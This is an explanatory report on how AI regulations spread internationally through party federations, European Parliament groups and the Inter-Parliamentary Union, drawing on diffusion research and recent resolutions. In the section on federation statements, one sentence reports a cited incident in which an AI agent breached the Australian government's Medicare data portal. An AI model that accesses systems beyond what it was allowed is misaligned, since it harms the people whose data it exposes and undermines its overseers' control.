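# How Political Networks Spread AI Rules Between Countries

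## What spreads between countries, who carries it and why governments copy

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the likelihood that another government adopts it. Political scientists have traced it in fields such as pension reform and smoking bans. AI policies began to spread this way after 2017, when Canada launched what many scholars regard as the first national AI strategy. Governments writing AI rules since then have drawn on sister parties abroad, meetings of legislators, regional organisations and the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

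Single requirements spread between countries more often than whole laws do. One example is the duty to report serious AI incidents, which requires a company to tell an authority when its system has caused grave harm. A party federation, which is a standing alliance of national parties from several countries, can call for this duty in a resolution, and an international body of legislators can recommend it to its member parliaments, but neither text is binding. A treaty clause binds the states that ratify it, though it may let them choose how to carry it out. A statute has to settle details that the other texts can leave open: who must report, which events count, which authority receives the report, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't report.

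Laws that share the idea of incident reporting can differ a good deal in their details. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California's S.B. 53 and the EU's voluntary code of practice set deadlines by severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adds that S.B. 53 applies its reporting duties to "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

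*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a survey of the research, uses the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, which gives a general direction, and a model, which is one worked-out design. Models such as Chile's privatised pensions tend to spread with few changes. Principles such as universal health coverage prompt reforms in many countries, but those reforms differ widely. A phrase in a resolution is a principle, so whoever imports it must write the rest. This is one stage at which the rule can be diluted, by narrowing its scope, softening its wording, setting a later date or naming no enforcer.

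### The provisions an AI law can contain

A provision is a single rule inside a law or guideline. Most of those in AI laws fall into eight kinds.

- Prohibitions ban a use outright. The AI Act's first measures, which took effect in February 2025, covered practices such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records.
- Duties on high-risk systems put stricter rules on AI because of its use, for example in hiring or policing. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, find this risk-based approach in many broad AI laws, with little agreement on which systems count as high-risk.
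- Duties on general-purpose models attach to the model itself, which companies may build into many products. S.B. 53 picks out its models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- Testing rules require someone to examine a model's dangerous abilities. Illinois S.B. 315 obliges developers to bring in outside evaluators; S.B. 53 only asks them to disclose whether they did.
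- Incident reporting makes companies notify an authority after serious harm.
- Labelling rules make AI-generated content recognisable. China issued final rules of this kind in March 2025.
- Liability rules decide who pays for damage. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.
- A regulator is the body that enforces the rest. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped hold mandates older than general-purpose AI.

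Governments have written far more AI strategies than binding AI laws. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 published national AI strategies at the end of 2025, with another 30 in progress. Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, estimates that roughly 27 countries have binding AI-specific legislation. Such counts depend heavily on how researchers treat the EU, because the AI Act applies in all 27 member states and can be recorded as one decision or as 27. Stanford HAI covers only the G20 countries, which had no AI-related laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. It warns that a large law with many AI provisions counts only once, and that the number of laws is a poor measure of their significance.

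In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, none of which hosts a leading AI developer, 22 percent of the relevant provisions are hard law, which is binding and enforceable. Much of the rest is soft law, meaning guidance, codes and strategies that offer advice or make commitments without legal force.

### Who carries a provision

Members of political networks are elected politicians or their parties. These networks include party federations and parliamentary networks, whose members are parliaments or legislators from several countries. Party groups, which sit and vote together across national lines, do similar work inside the European Parliament. Elected politicians can introduce, amend or vote down a bill. Members of official networks are civil servants, regulators and technical bodies. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and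 Science links government bodies that evaluate AI models.

Officials cannot create a legal duty alone, but they often draft the bill that a minister presents, then write the guidance and design the forms. Politicians decide whether companies must report incidents, for example, and officials have a large say in which incidents count as "serious". Their influence is limited, though, since almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found lacks the power to act on its own results.

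Older evidence suggests that contact of this sort matters. Virginia Gray's 1973 study of American states linked the spread of policies to how intensively their officials dealt with one another, and a study of Swiss cantons found that intergovernmental institutions helped them learn from each other's health policies. But network evidence is hard to interpret because similar actors tend to associate with one another, which sociologists call homophily. Social democratic parties, for example, join a shared federation because they already agree about a great deal. If they later back similar AI rules, the federation may have persuaded them, or they might have backed them anyway.

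Companies also spread provisions. While US states were debating their main bills on advanced AI, the AI developer Anthropic published a transparency framework and offered it to state, federal and international legislators. A provision that appears in two legislatures may therefore have reached both from one company's policy staff, without politicians or regulators passing it from one to the other.

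### Four reasons to copy

The standard list of mechanisms is coercion, competition, learning and emulation. It comes from *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) applies the same four to American cities and calls emulation "imitation".

Learning occurs when policymakers change their beliefs about a policy after watching it elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues propose testing for it by checking whether measurable success in one country raises the odds of adoption in others. The nearest AI example comes from US states. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York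 contains that requirement, and the lighter S.B. 53 became law a year after the veto. Legislators seem to have learnt what a governor will sign. Shipan and Volden would count this as learning, because their definition includes the politics of adoption as well as the results. But the example is not evidence that anyone has learnt which rules prevent harm. CSIS also attributes the change to lobbying by AI companies and others, which could have produced the same bills without any legislator studying another state. Committee papers that discuss the veto would support the learning explanation.

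Competition means governments adjust their rules to attract or keep investment and trade. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that the British government pledged AI regulation and then concentrated on securing US investment. Here the pressure stopped a rule from spreading, which still counts as diffusion if other countries' choices caused it. Competition can also raise standards when firms that already meet a strict rule in a large foreign market want the same rule at home. The spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels effect, works partly this way.

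If competition drives copying, we would expect a government to follow its actual rivals. Gilardi's example is bilateral investment treaties. A country that exports coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one after other coffee exporters to Europe have signed, but not after steel exporters to North America have. Similarly, if competition drove Britain's AI policy, Britain would watch the terms that France or Canada offer AI companies. If Britain mainly feared losing access to American technology, it would watch the US government, a case closer to coercion than to competition.

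Emulation is copying a policy in order to resemble the government that adopted it, whereas learning focuses on the policy itself. Shipan and Volden compare the emulator to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. National AI strategies fit this description rather well. Of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national research and 68 commit to ethical AI, while human rights goals and arrangements for public participation vary widely. A strategy now seems to need ethical language to appear respectable.

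Two patterns would support that reading. Governments that imitate are likely to adopt a rule quickly or not at all, since they have no results to wait for. They are also likely to adopt rules they have no means of carrying out. Simmons and colleagues cite a precedent in the welfare treaties of the International Labour Organization. Many states ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

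In coercion, a stronger party uses threats, conditions or a weaker party's dependence to get a policy adopted. The US federal government has tried this with its own states. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Between countries, the clearest case is EU accession, because candidates must adopt all EU legislation, which now includes the AI Act. To prove coercion, Simmons and colleagues require a researcher to name the coercing party, show that it wanted the policy and identify the channel. The states that adopt the policy should also be those most dependent on that party. A condition alone is weak evidence of coercion. Several studies found no link between World Bank loans and the pension reforms the bank favoured, and some governments welcome outside pressure because it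 helps them justify reforms they already wanted. Scholars also disagree about whether to count coercion among the mechanisms that spread policies. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus only on the other three.

Shipan and Volden tested separately for learning, competition, imitation and coercion in the spread of three kinds of smoking restriction among the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction. They measured competition by the number of people living within about ten miles in cities without one, relative to the city's own size. Imitation meant following the nearest bigger city, and coercion meant a state law that covered the city or barred it from acting. They found that all four influenced whether cities adopted restrictions. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and larger cities learnt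 more and imitated less.

The design needs hundreds of adopters and decades of data, and AI rules have neither. It also assumes that the number of earlier adopters can serve as a measure of learning, which Shipan and Volden say holds only because smoking restrictions turned out to work. Laws such as S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, have not yet been shown to work, so counting the adopters of incident reporting would show little more than how popular the requirement is.

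### Telling influence from coincidence

Before asking which mechanism spread a policy, a researcher has to show that one country influenced another. Convergence, the growing similarity of policies, is not enough to show this. Countries can adopt similar policies without paying attention to each other, and influence can also make policies diverge, as when a country weakens its rules because a rival has strict ones.

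Governments with similar problems often adopt similar instruments without copying each other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 17 registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. If registers spread by copying, those set up within two years of each other, or in the same region, should be more alike than the rest. Das and Guha found no convergence over time and no clear regional clustering. The registers did share a core of descriptive fields, but any office that lists its software will probably record what a system does and who runs it. The result does not rule out copying in particular cases, but it does mean that a common label and a few common fields are weak evidence of it.

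A shared shock can also lead governments to act at about the same time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges (2025)*, a taxonomy of AI regulation, dates the shift from soft to hard law to the spread of generative AI at the end of that year. During 2023, China issued interim measures on generative AI, the US president signed an executive order on AI safety, and EU negotiators reached a compromise text of the AI Act. All three governments were reacting to the same product. Some contagion may also have occurred, but on a chart of adoptions over time the whole cluster would look like contagion.

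A third reason countries have similar rules is that they belong to the same treaty or organization. Two countries that ratify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI may enact matching clauses to comply with it, without either copying the other. Any influence came earlier, among the people who negotiated the text. Francis Galton raised the general difficulty in 1889, at a talk on the marriage customs of different peoples, remarking that some of the customs might be "duplicate copies of the same original". Comparative researchers still call it Galton's problem.

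Schwab and colleagues find that duties to report AI incidents mostly run through channels that countries had already built for other purposes. Two countries may therefore have similar duties because their older reporting systems were similar, rather than because one copied the other.

Researchers usually start by assuming that each government decided alone, so anyone who claims that one government influenced another must provide the evidence. Quantitative researchers test that assumption with statistical models of adoption over time, and most conclude that policies do spread between countries. They have had less success explaining why. Gilardi (2010) judges that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to separate learning, competition and emulation. One event can also set off several of these mechanisms at once, since a neighbour's new law offers information, changes the terms of competition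 and sets an example.

Documents and people provide better evidence that a single provision spread from one country to another. Das and Guha would count a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or policymakers' own account of their decisions. Sometimes the text of a law also reveals copying. Gilardi retells how Venezuelan legislators copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that their law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and listed Venezuela itself as a tax haven.

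AI provisions seldom show their origin so plainly. The phrase "report serious incidents" is too common to trace, and even an exact number can mislead. A new AI law with a 72-hour reporting deadline might have taken it from New York's RAISE Act or from the EU's data protection regulation, which since 2018 has given companies 72 hours to report a data breach. Only the drafting papers or the drafters could confirm the source.

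## Party federations and party groups

Parties sometimes copy one another across borders years before their governments do. Bill Clinton won the US presidency in 1992 as a "New Democrat", and over the next few years the British Labour Party under Tony Blair moved towards similar positions on crime and welfare, where it stressed claimants' responsibility to look for work. Much of this copying took place between politicians and campaign staff while Labour was still in opposition, so a comparison of the two countries' laws alone would not show it. After Labour took office in 1997, it became a model for social democrats on the continent.

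AI rules could spread through party federations and party groups, which keep politicians from many countries in contact. A rule that one member has passed at home may appear in another member's election manifesto.

### How a position travels between parties

Parties usually start borrowing policies from abroad when a foreign party wins an election. A party can't calculate the best programme for its next campaign, because opinion polls show which issues voters care about but are a poor guide to how a new policy would change their votes. Copying a recent winner is a shortcut. Winners are also easy to notice, since parties in government get far more press coverage than opposition parties of the same size. *Party Policy Diffusion* (Böhmelt, Ezrow and colleagues, 2016) treats this copying as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves effort and sometimes misleads. For example, a programme that wins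 in a country with left-leaning voters may lose in one where the centre ground lies further right.

Politicians then hear the details from their foreign allies. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right federation, holds a congress for delegates of its national parties every three years. The party groups in the European Parliament meet much more often, in Brussels to prepare for each plenary session and in Strasbourg during it. They also host ministers and front-bench politicians from national parties, send delegations to those parties, and publish studies and newsletters for them. *Party policy diffusion in the European multilevel space* (Wolkenstein, Senninger and Bischof, 2019) describes these regular meetings as the main opportunity for parties to learn about each other's policies.

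Party foundations, which are think tanks attached to a party family, can go into more detail than a party congress. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the European social democrats' foundation, held an expert meeting in Berlin in April 2026 on lessons from Nordic countries' use of AI in the public sector. At such a meeting, a civil servant or party researcher can ask what a rule cost and which parts of it failed.

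The next stage is the manifesto, which typically takes two to three years to draft. Research departments and committees write sections, then send them to the leadership and activists for revision. Suppose a Nordic government had made AI companies report serious incidents, and a German politician heard about it in Berlin. The politician, or someone they had convinced, would have to reach the right committee at the right time and then defend the idea through every revision. The party would still need to win office, probably in a coalition whose other members had their own views on AI, before a minister would ask officials to turn a manifesto sentence into a bill.

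Wolkenstein and colleagues add that a party is several organisations at once. Its members of parliament and ministers, its headquarters and its ordinary members may all have foreign contacts, and these contacts may push the party towards different policies. The people at group meetings are mostly members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and staff, who are not necessarily influential in their national parties. Activists tend to care more about policy than about winning elections, so they may press the leadership to adopt a foreign idea that it expects to lose votes.

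Parties also vary in what they take over. Wolkenstein and colleagues distinguish principles (basic values), aims (broad ways to realise them) and policies (concrete means). For AI, "humans should stay in control" is a principle, "the state should find out when AI systems cause harm" is an aim, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting to a named authority is a policy. They argue that parties can learn only about aims and policies, since nobody can observe whether a principle has worked. Emulation can spread all three, but Wolkenstein and colleagues expect it to favour principles, because a large alliance can agree on principles more easily than on measures. For example, the EPP's members all endorse the "social market economy", but the EPP doesn't define what that requires.

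### Parties follow foreign governments

Böhmelt and colleagues tested the start of this chain by examining whether parties moved towards the positions of foreign parties that had recently governed. They used data on 215 parties in 26 European democracies between 1977 and 2010. They measured party positions with left-right scores from the Comparative Manifesto Project, which codes the content of election manifestos, and rescaled the scores to run from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

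The study found that parties followed winning parties abroad. The average party had about 22 of these to follow. If all of them moved one point to the right, the party would move 0.08 points in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. A small indirect effect, about 0.003 points, came through domestic rivals that had themselves followed a foreign party. A conservative party might in this way adopt a rule that its social democratic opponents had imported. Belonging to the same broad camp of left, centre or right made no difference.

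The main estimate is weak evidence of foreign influence. The model gives every party in a country the same list of foreign governing parties, all with equal weight. The lists for French and Italian parties differ only because each omits its own country's governing parties. The model also removes whatever affects all parties in a given year, which includes nearly everything the lists have in common. The estimate therefore depends on the differences those omissions create. A model that links each party only to its own allies has more variation to use, since two parties in one country are then linked to different governments.

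### The effect of sharing a party group

Senninger, Bischof and Ezrow, in *How Transnational Party Alliances Influence National Parties’ Policies* (2022), used the same 215 parties and years, but linked parties through their groups in the European Parliament. Their spatial-lag model explains each party's behaviour using the earlier behaviour of the parties it is linked to. "Spatial" here refers to political ties rather than distance on a map.

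y<sub>it</sub> = φ y<sub>i,t−1</sub> + β x<sub>i,t−1</sub> + ρ W y<sub>i,e−1</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

- y<sub>it</sub> is the left-right position of party i in year t, and y<sub>i,t−1</sub> is its position a year earlier. φ (phi) measures how much of the old position carries over.
- x<sub>i,t−1</sub> stands for the control variables, also a year old: the position of the median voter, the country's economic globalisation and the product of the two. β (beta) measures their effects.
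- W is a table of ones and zeros that records who is linked to whom. A foreign party gets a one if it shares party i's group and was in government in the year before its own country's last election.
- W y<sub>i,e−1</sub> adds up the positions of those linked parties, taken from the year before that election. ρ (rho) measures the pull of this sum on party i.
- λ<sub>i</sub> (lambda) captures anything permanent about party i, and τ<sub>t</sub> (tau) anything that affected all parties in year t. ε<sub>it</sub> (epsilon) is the error, the part that the model leaves unexplained.

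The lag e−1 allows for the time it takes to write a manifesto. For example, the model assumes that Dutch parties at the 2002 election respond to British Labour's 1997 position. Senninger and colleagues also ran the equation with a second version of W, which links parties to governing parties in other groups. The effects below show how far an average party moves if all its linked parties move one point.

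| Foreign parties recently in government | Average number | Short run | Long run | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same party group | 1.97 | 0.003 | 0.013 | Yes |
| In other party groups | 7.82 | 0.001 | 0.007 | No |

The short-run figure is ρ multiplied by the number of linked parties. For the same group, ρ rounds to 0.002 and the average party has about two governing allies. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 0.003.

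The long-run figure follows from φ, which is 0.749. Suppose both allies move one point to the right and stay there. In the first year the party moves by 0.003. In the second it keeps about three-quarters of that shift and adds a further 0.003, which brings it to just over 0.005. The additions continue, each carried forward at the same rate, and the total approaches

0.003 × (1 + 0.749 + 0.749² + …) = 0.003 ÷ (1 − 0.749) ≈ 0.012.

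Senninger and colleagues report 0.013 because they worked with unrounded numbers. About nine-tenths of the movement arrives within eight years.

These effects are tiny. A typical party sits almost a full point from the average on the 1 to 10 scale, so voters would not notice a shift of 0.013 (0.29 on the manifesto project's original scale of −100 to +100). The effect is somewhat larger for social democrats because they had about six governing allies on average. By the same calculation, their shift is roughly 0.02 points in the short run and 0.07 in the long run.

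The two rows of the table also differ less than they appear to. The same-group effect is distinguishable from zero and the other-group effect isn't, but the two estimates are close enough that either could be the larger. The same-group effect was larger in 894 of the 1,000 simulations Senninger and colleagues ran, which favors their argument but falls short of the usual 95 percent standard. Comparing the effects per ally might be fairer, and by that measure the estimated effect of a party in the same group is about ten times that of a party in another group. Extending the data to 2016 weakened the result, as ρ fell to 0.001 and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

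The model also does not distinguish changes in allies' positions from changes in how many allies are in government. Senninger and colleagues add up the allies' positions instead of averaging them, since an average would imply that a party gives ten governing allies no more attention in total than it would give one. But the sum also rises when another ally enters government, even if no party has changed position. In the late 1990s, social democrats were governing almost everywhere in Western Europe while their parties moved towards the centre. Part of the estimated effect may come from that coincidence.

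Most importantly, the study measures left-right position, which mainly concerns the state's role in the economy. A party could adopt an ally's rule on AI incident reporting without moving on this scale, and two parties could move by the same amount because of different policies. The data also end before any of these parties had AI regulation to copy. The study supports the idea that parties influence each other through party groups, but it does not show how well a single provision spreads this way.

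### Why social democrats copy one another most

Senninger and colleagues estimated the effect for each group and found the clearest result among the social democrats. They found no significant effect among the EPP's parties or the liberals. The effect was large for Union for Europe of the Nations, a small nationalist group, but it came from a handful of cases because the group's members had on average fewer than one governing ally.

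Schleiter, Böhmelt and colleagues argue in *Social Democratic Party Exceptionalism and Transnational Policy Linkages* that party family affects copying only when two conditions hold. The family must have strong cross-border organisations, so that party strategists learn about their allies' programmes, and its members must face a problem that other parties don't share, so that an ally's solution is the most relevant one available.

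Social democrats met both conditions from the 1970s. They had the Socialist International, a worldwide federation, and the Party of European Socialists (PES), where leaders used meetings to persuade each other. Blair told the 1997 PES congress in Malmö to "modernize or die". In 1999 he and the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder published a joint programme drafted by their two strategists. Social democratic parties everywhere were losing their industrial working-class voters and facing competition from the Greens. Christian democrats and conservatives had less in common. They disagreed about religion, welfare and European integration, and the decline of the industrial working class gave them more opportunities than problems.

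Schleiter and colleagues tested this on 264 parties from 1977 to 2017. If all governing social democrats abroad moved one point, social democratic parties would move 0.0045 points in the short run and 0.025 in the long run. The underlying estimate in their preferred model is significant only at the 10 percent level. Christian democrats and conservatives didn't follow their own family, and their estimates are slightly negative.

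This appears to conflict with the findings of Senninger and colleagues, who also linked social democrats by party family instead of by party group and found no effect. The two teams used different periods, sets of parties and control variables, and either result may depend on those choices.

Shared shocks are another problem for this explanation, because they can move parties in the same direction without any copying. The models remove shocks that hit every party in a given year, but they don't fully remove the loss of industrial voters, which hit one party family much harder than the rest. Blair and Schröder's joint paper shows that they influenced one another, but it is hard to tell from manifesto scores how much of the movement of twenty-odd other parties came from such contact and how much came from each party losing the same kind of voters.

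Social democratic parties are nevertheless the most likely to spread AI rules between countries. If their federations have not passed on any so far, the federations of other party families are even less likely to have done so.

### What the federations have said about AI

In Tirana, Albania, member parties of the Socialist International adopted a declaration on technology, AI and new forms of communication. It raises concerns about job losses, the power of large technology companies, disinformation and facial recognition. Its commitments are general. Members are to support laws that guarantee "algorithmic fairness", public oversight and a right to know how decisions affecting citizens are made. They are also to treat digital literacy as a universal right and back public and open-source alternatives to the dominant AI models.

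The PES took a more practical step in December 2025, when it mandated a working group on AI. Its chair is Katarina Barley, a German social democrat and vice-president of the European Parliament. FEPS's *DON'T let AI take over your capability to THINK and be CREATIVE* (2026) features her as a podcast guest. Unlike a congress, a working group can let national parties settle the wording of a clause before any of them writes a manifesto.

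The largest gathering was the Global Progressive Mobilisation in Barcelona on 17 and 18 April 2026, which more than 5,000 people attended. The Spanish Socialists hosted it with the PES, the Socialist International and the Progressive Alliance, a network of more than 140 parties and organisations. According to the Progressive Alliance's *Building Progressive Internationalism Together* (2026), the network had named five priorities beforehand, from climate justice to gender equality, and AI wasn't among them. None of the joint declaration's six headings is on technology. In the debates, Tim Klüssendorf, general secretary of the German Social Democrats, argued that AI should serve the public good and not private manipulation. Agence Europe's *Call for global progressive mobilisation for defence of peace, wealth redistribution* (2026), a short news summary of the final statement, includes half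 a line on AI, a call for it to be "controlled by humans".

The International Union of Socialist Youth (IUSY) passed two resolutions in July 2026. Its European committee adopted *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Control* (2026), which contains five demands on regulation, company power, workers, surveillance and the role of public authorities. Its American committee adopted *For just and sustainable technological and economic development* (2026), which is more concerned with financial bubbles, water and energy use, and jobs for graduates.

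Outside the social democratic family, CDN, a network of young Greens in Eastern Europe, voted 35 to 0, with 6 abstentions, for *Keeping green values in the age of AI* (2025). The paper calls for every country in the region to adopt detailed AI policies and for a complete ban on AI in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The social democratic group in the European Parliament (S&D) set out its position during a plenary debate in October 2026. In its press release *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026), the group cites a June incident in which an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal. It opposes reopening the AI Act or the EU's data protection regulation, and it calls on the European Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, a proposal withdrawn in early 2025.

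The texts differ in how much a legislator could take from them. The table gives the most exact clause in each.

| Text | Most exact clause | Who has to act | Threshold, deadline or enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist International, Tirana Declaration | Companies that gain from automation should help pay its social cost | Companies | None |
| IUSY, European committee | Restrict or ban AI in surveillance, policing, warfare and migration control where it threatens human rights | Public authorities, by implication | None |
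| IUSY, American committee | Strengthen rules to limit financial volatility and resource use and to protect young people | Governments, by implication | None |
| CDN, Green youth network | Ban AI in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Eastern European governments | None |
| S&D Group, press release | Bring back the AI Liability Directive | The European Commission | None stated, but the withdrawn proposal exists as a legal text |

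Only the Tirana clause puts a duty directly on companies, and it concerns taxes and training for displaced workers. It sets no rate and does not define a company that gains from automation. The Green ban is the most complete rule in the table because a total prohibition needs no threshold, though a statute would still have to define mass surveillance. The socialist youth version is weaker because it applies only where AI "threatens human rights and civil liberties", which leaves each government to decide whether its own border cameras meet that test.

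None of the five texts mentions incident reporting, outside testing for dangerous abilities, or a compute threshold, which are the provisions that newer American state laws on advanced AI rely on. The centre-left federations treat AI mostly as a matter of jobs, corporate power and civil liberties, so a party that drew its AI policy from them would have almost no policy on the safety of the most capable models.

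How exact a demand is seems to depend partly on how many parties have to agree to it. The Socialist International has members on several continents, some in government and some in opposition, and few demands would suit all their legal systems. The S&D Group works inside one legislature and can name a particular directive. Its demand takes one line because the Commission has already written the details. This fits what Wolkenstein and colleagues expect of large alliances, although the comparison involves very few texts.

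The pattern comes from the centre left and one Green youth network, and conservatives, liberals and nationalists may write more precise or vaguer clauses than socialists do. The centre-right EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, has also published on AI, in *Shaping AI before it shapes society*. If Schleiter and colleagues are right, though, even a precise clause from a centre-right federation such as the International Democracy Union would be less likely to reach its member parties' manifestos, because those parties pay less attention to one another than centre-left parties do.

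### Looking for a federation text in national law

There is no known case of a national AI bill or election manifesto taking a clause from one of these texts. This is weaker evidence against the channel than it seems, because the texts are so recent. Manifestos take two to three years to write, and bills come later still. In Böhmelt and colleagues' data, parties respond to a foreign party's position after an average of about three to five years, depending on how the researchers fill the gaps between elections. A resolution passed in July 2026 would be unlikely to appear in national programmes before 2028.

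The only text whose path is documented moved in the opposite direction. The European committee's socialist youth resolution began as *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Control*, a proposal by AUF, the youth wing of the Norwegian Labour Party. AUF submitted it on behalf of the Nordic social democratic youth federation, with the support of the Swedish, Danish, Finnish and Faroese organisations. IUSY adopted the text word for word, including the misprint "TheArtificial intelligence" at the start. Like the Venezuelan blacklist that included Venezuela, the repeated mistake is stronger evidence of copying than shared ideas would be.

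A few national organisations wrote the text, and the federation adopted it on behalf of its wider membership. Youth wings in other countries could still take it up and pass it to their parent parties. But if these demands later appeared in a Norwegian or Swedish manifesto, that would be no reason to credit the federation, because the same people might have put them there directly.

Shared vocabulary also makes influence hard to trace. The Tirana Declaration and the S&D Group's press release both use "human-centric", and the Tirana text refers to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. A national party that promises human-centric AI might have taken the phrase from a socialist congress, the UN, the EU or a consultant.

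Wolkenstein and colleagues suggest ways to trace influence between parties. Plagiarism software can compare party texts and show whether parties share a concrete measure or only an aim. Interviews and party archives can establish who met whom before a position changed; historians of the EPP have used both to reconstruct how its leaders reached common positions on European treaties. Researchers could also run an experiment, sending some conservative members of parliament a description of an AI law passed by conservatives abroad, sending others the same description credited to social democrats, and comparing the replies. This would directly test whether the party label helps a provision spread, which manifesto scores can't do.

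### Are Europe-wide parties too weak to matter?

One objection to this channel is that federations such as the PES and the EPP have little power. Until 2004 they depended on the party groups in the European Parliament for most of their money and staff. They now receive funds directly from the EU budget, but national parties still choose their own candidates and write their own manifestos. Since the 1990s, PES rules have allowed majority votes on some EU matters, and a few of its decisions can bind member parties, but these powers fall far short of letting it decide what the German Social Democrats put in an AI bill.

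Senninger and colleagues accept the point about the federations but reply that parties have contact through the party groups. MEPs from different countries have to agree on amendments and votes every month, which gives them a reason to learn what their colleagues' parties have done at home. Their result for social democrats supports this reply, since they found an effect among members of the same group but none among members of the same family. The AI texts are at least consistent with it, since the most usable demand came from a group and the broadest ones came from federations.

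The reply applies only inside the EU, however. Australian Labor, the Brazilian Workers' Party and the Chilean Socialists sent speakers to Barcelona, but none has colleagues in a European party group. British Labour lost its seats in the European Parliament when the United Kingdom left the EU. These parties are connected through congresses, foundations and personal ties, which nobody has measured the way Senninger and colleagues measured the party groups.

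Inside the EU, the groups can also influence binding law much more directly than through a manifesto. The S&D Group says it led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, and in 2026 it opposed parts of the AI Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act and postponed part of it. In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. It calls for the Commission to propose a law on the use of algorithms to manage workers. If the Commission agrees and the law passes, it will apply in all 27 member states, including those whose governing parties never mentioned the subject to voters.

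## Networks of parliaments

Unlike party federations, parliamentary networks connect politicians who often disagree about a great deal. At the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, legislators from Germany, Iran, Russia and Sweden amend the same text. The IPU had 183 member parliaments when it issued the press release *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025), so a provision it endorses can reach far more legislators than one endorsed by a party congress, but it also has to suit nearly all of them.

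### How a resolution takes shape

The IPU took a year to write its resolution on AI. Delegates began discussing it at an assembly in Angola in October 2023, and two MPs, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, became its co-rapporteurs, the members who prepare the draft. *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024) describes three online workshops the two MPs ran for legislators between January and March 2024. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and Martin Ulbrich, a European Commission expert on AI policy. Ulbrich spoke on 6 March, a week before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Workshops like these let EU officials brief legislators from countries where EU law doesn't apply.

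In July 2024, Rempel Garner and Lugangira published a draft with ten introductory paragraphs and nine requests. Delegations from 26 parliaments proposed 194 amendments, and the IPU's Forum of Women Parliamentarians proposed three more. A standing committee on democracy and human rights spent three days on them in Geneva that October. On the last day, the rapporteurs presented a revised draft, which the committee adopted by acclamation. The full assembly adopted it unanimously a day later. The final text, the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (2024), contains 25 requests.

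Delegations from 129 parliaments attended. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not send one because Congress isn't a member of the IPU. China is a member, and its delegation proposed amendments.

### What the delegations added, softened and dropped

The IPU published all the national amendments, so readers can see which ones survived. The table tracks nine that could have affected the content of a national law.

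| Proposal | Delegation | In the adopted text? |
|---|---|---|
| National laws should require transparency about AI systems, make public and private users accountable, and give victims a remedy | France | Yes, almost word for word |
| Standards should require companies to disclose their data use and the decision-making behind their AI applications | Bahrain | Yes, word for word |
| AI should have its own cybersecurity standards | Bahrain | Yes, word for word |
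| Parliaments should tackle privacy violations caused by AI surveillance and biometric categorisation | Thailand | Yes, almost word for word |
| Regulatory bodies should supervise AI development | France | No |
| AI-generated content should carry a compulsory watermark | Germany | No, only a call for tools that help people check where content comes from |
| Officials should supervise the AI that public authorities use | Finland | No |
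| Legal mechanisms should protect elections from AI-generated falsehoods | Bahrain | No |
| States should sign the Council of Europe's AI convention | Germany | No |

Most of the failed proposals named something specific that a government would have to set up, impose or sign, such as a regulator, a watermark or a treaty. The successful ones mostly described a result without specifying how to achieve it. For example, delegates accepted France's proposal that laws should hold the users of AI accountable, but not its proposal for bodies that would have done so.

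Lithuania, France and Romania also wanted the resolution to mention the Council of Europe's convention, which France's amendment described as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The adopted text refers only to "numerous international and regional initiatives". The IPU gives no reasons for individual decisions, but the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and a committee that wanted Russia's agreement was unlikely to recommend the Council's treaty.

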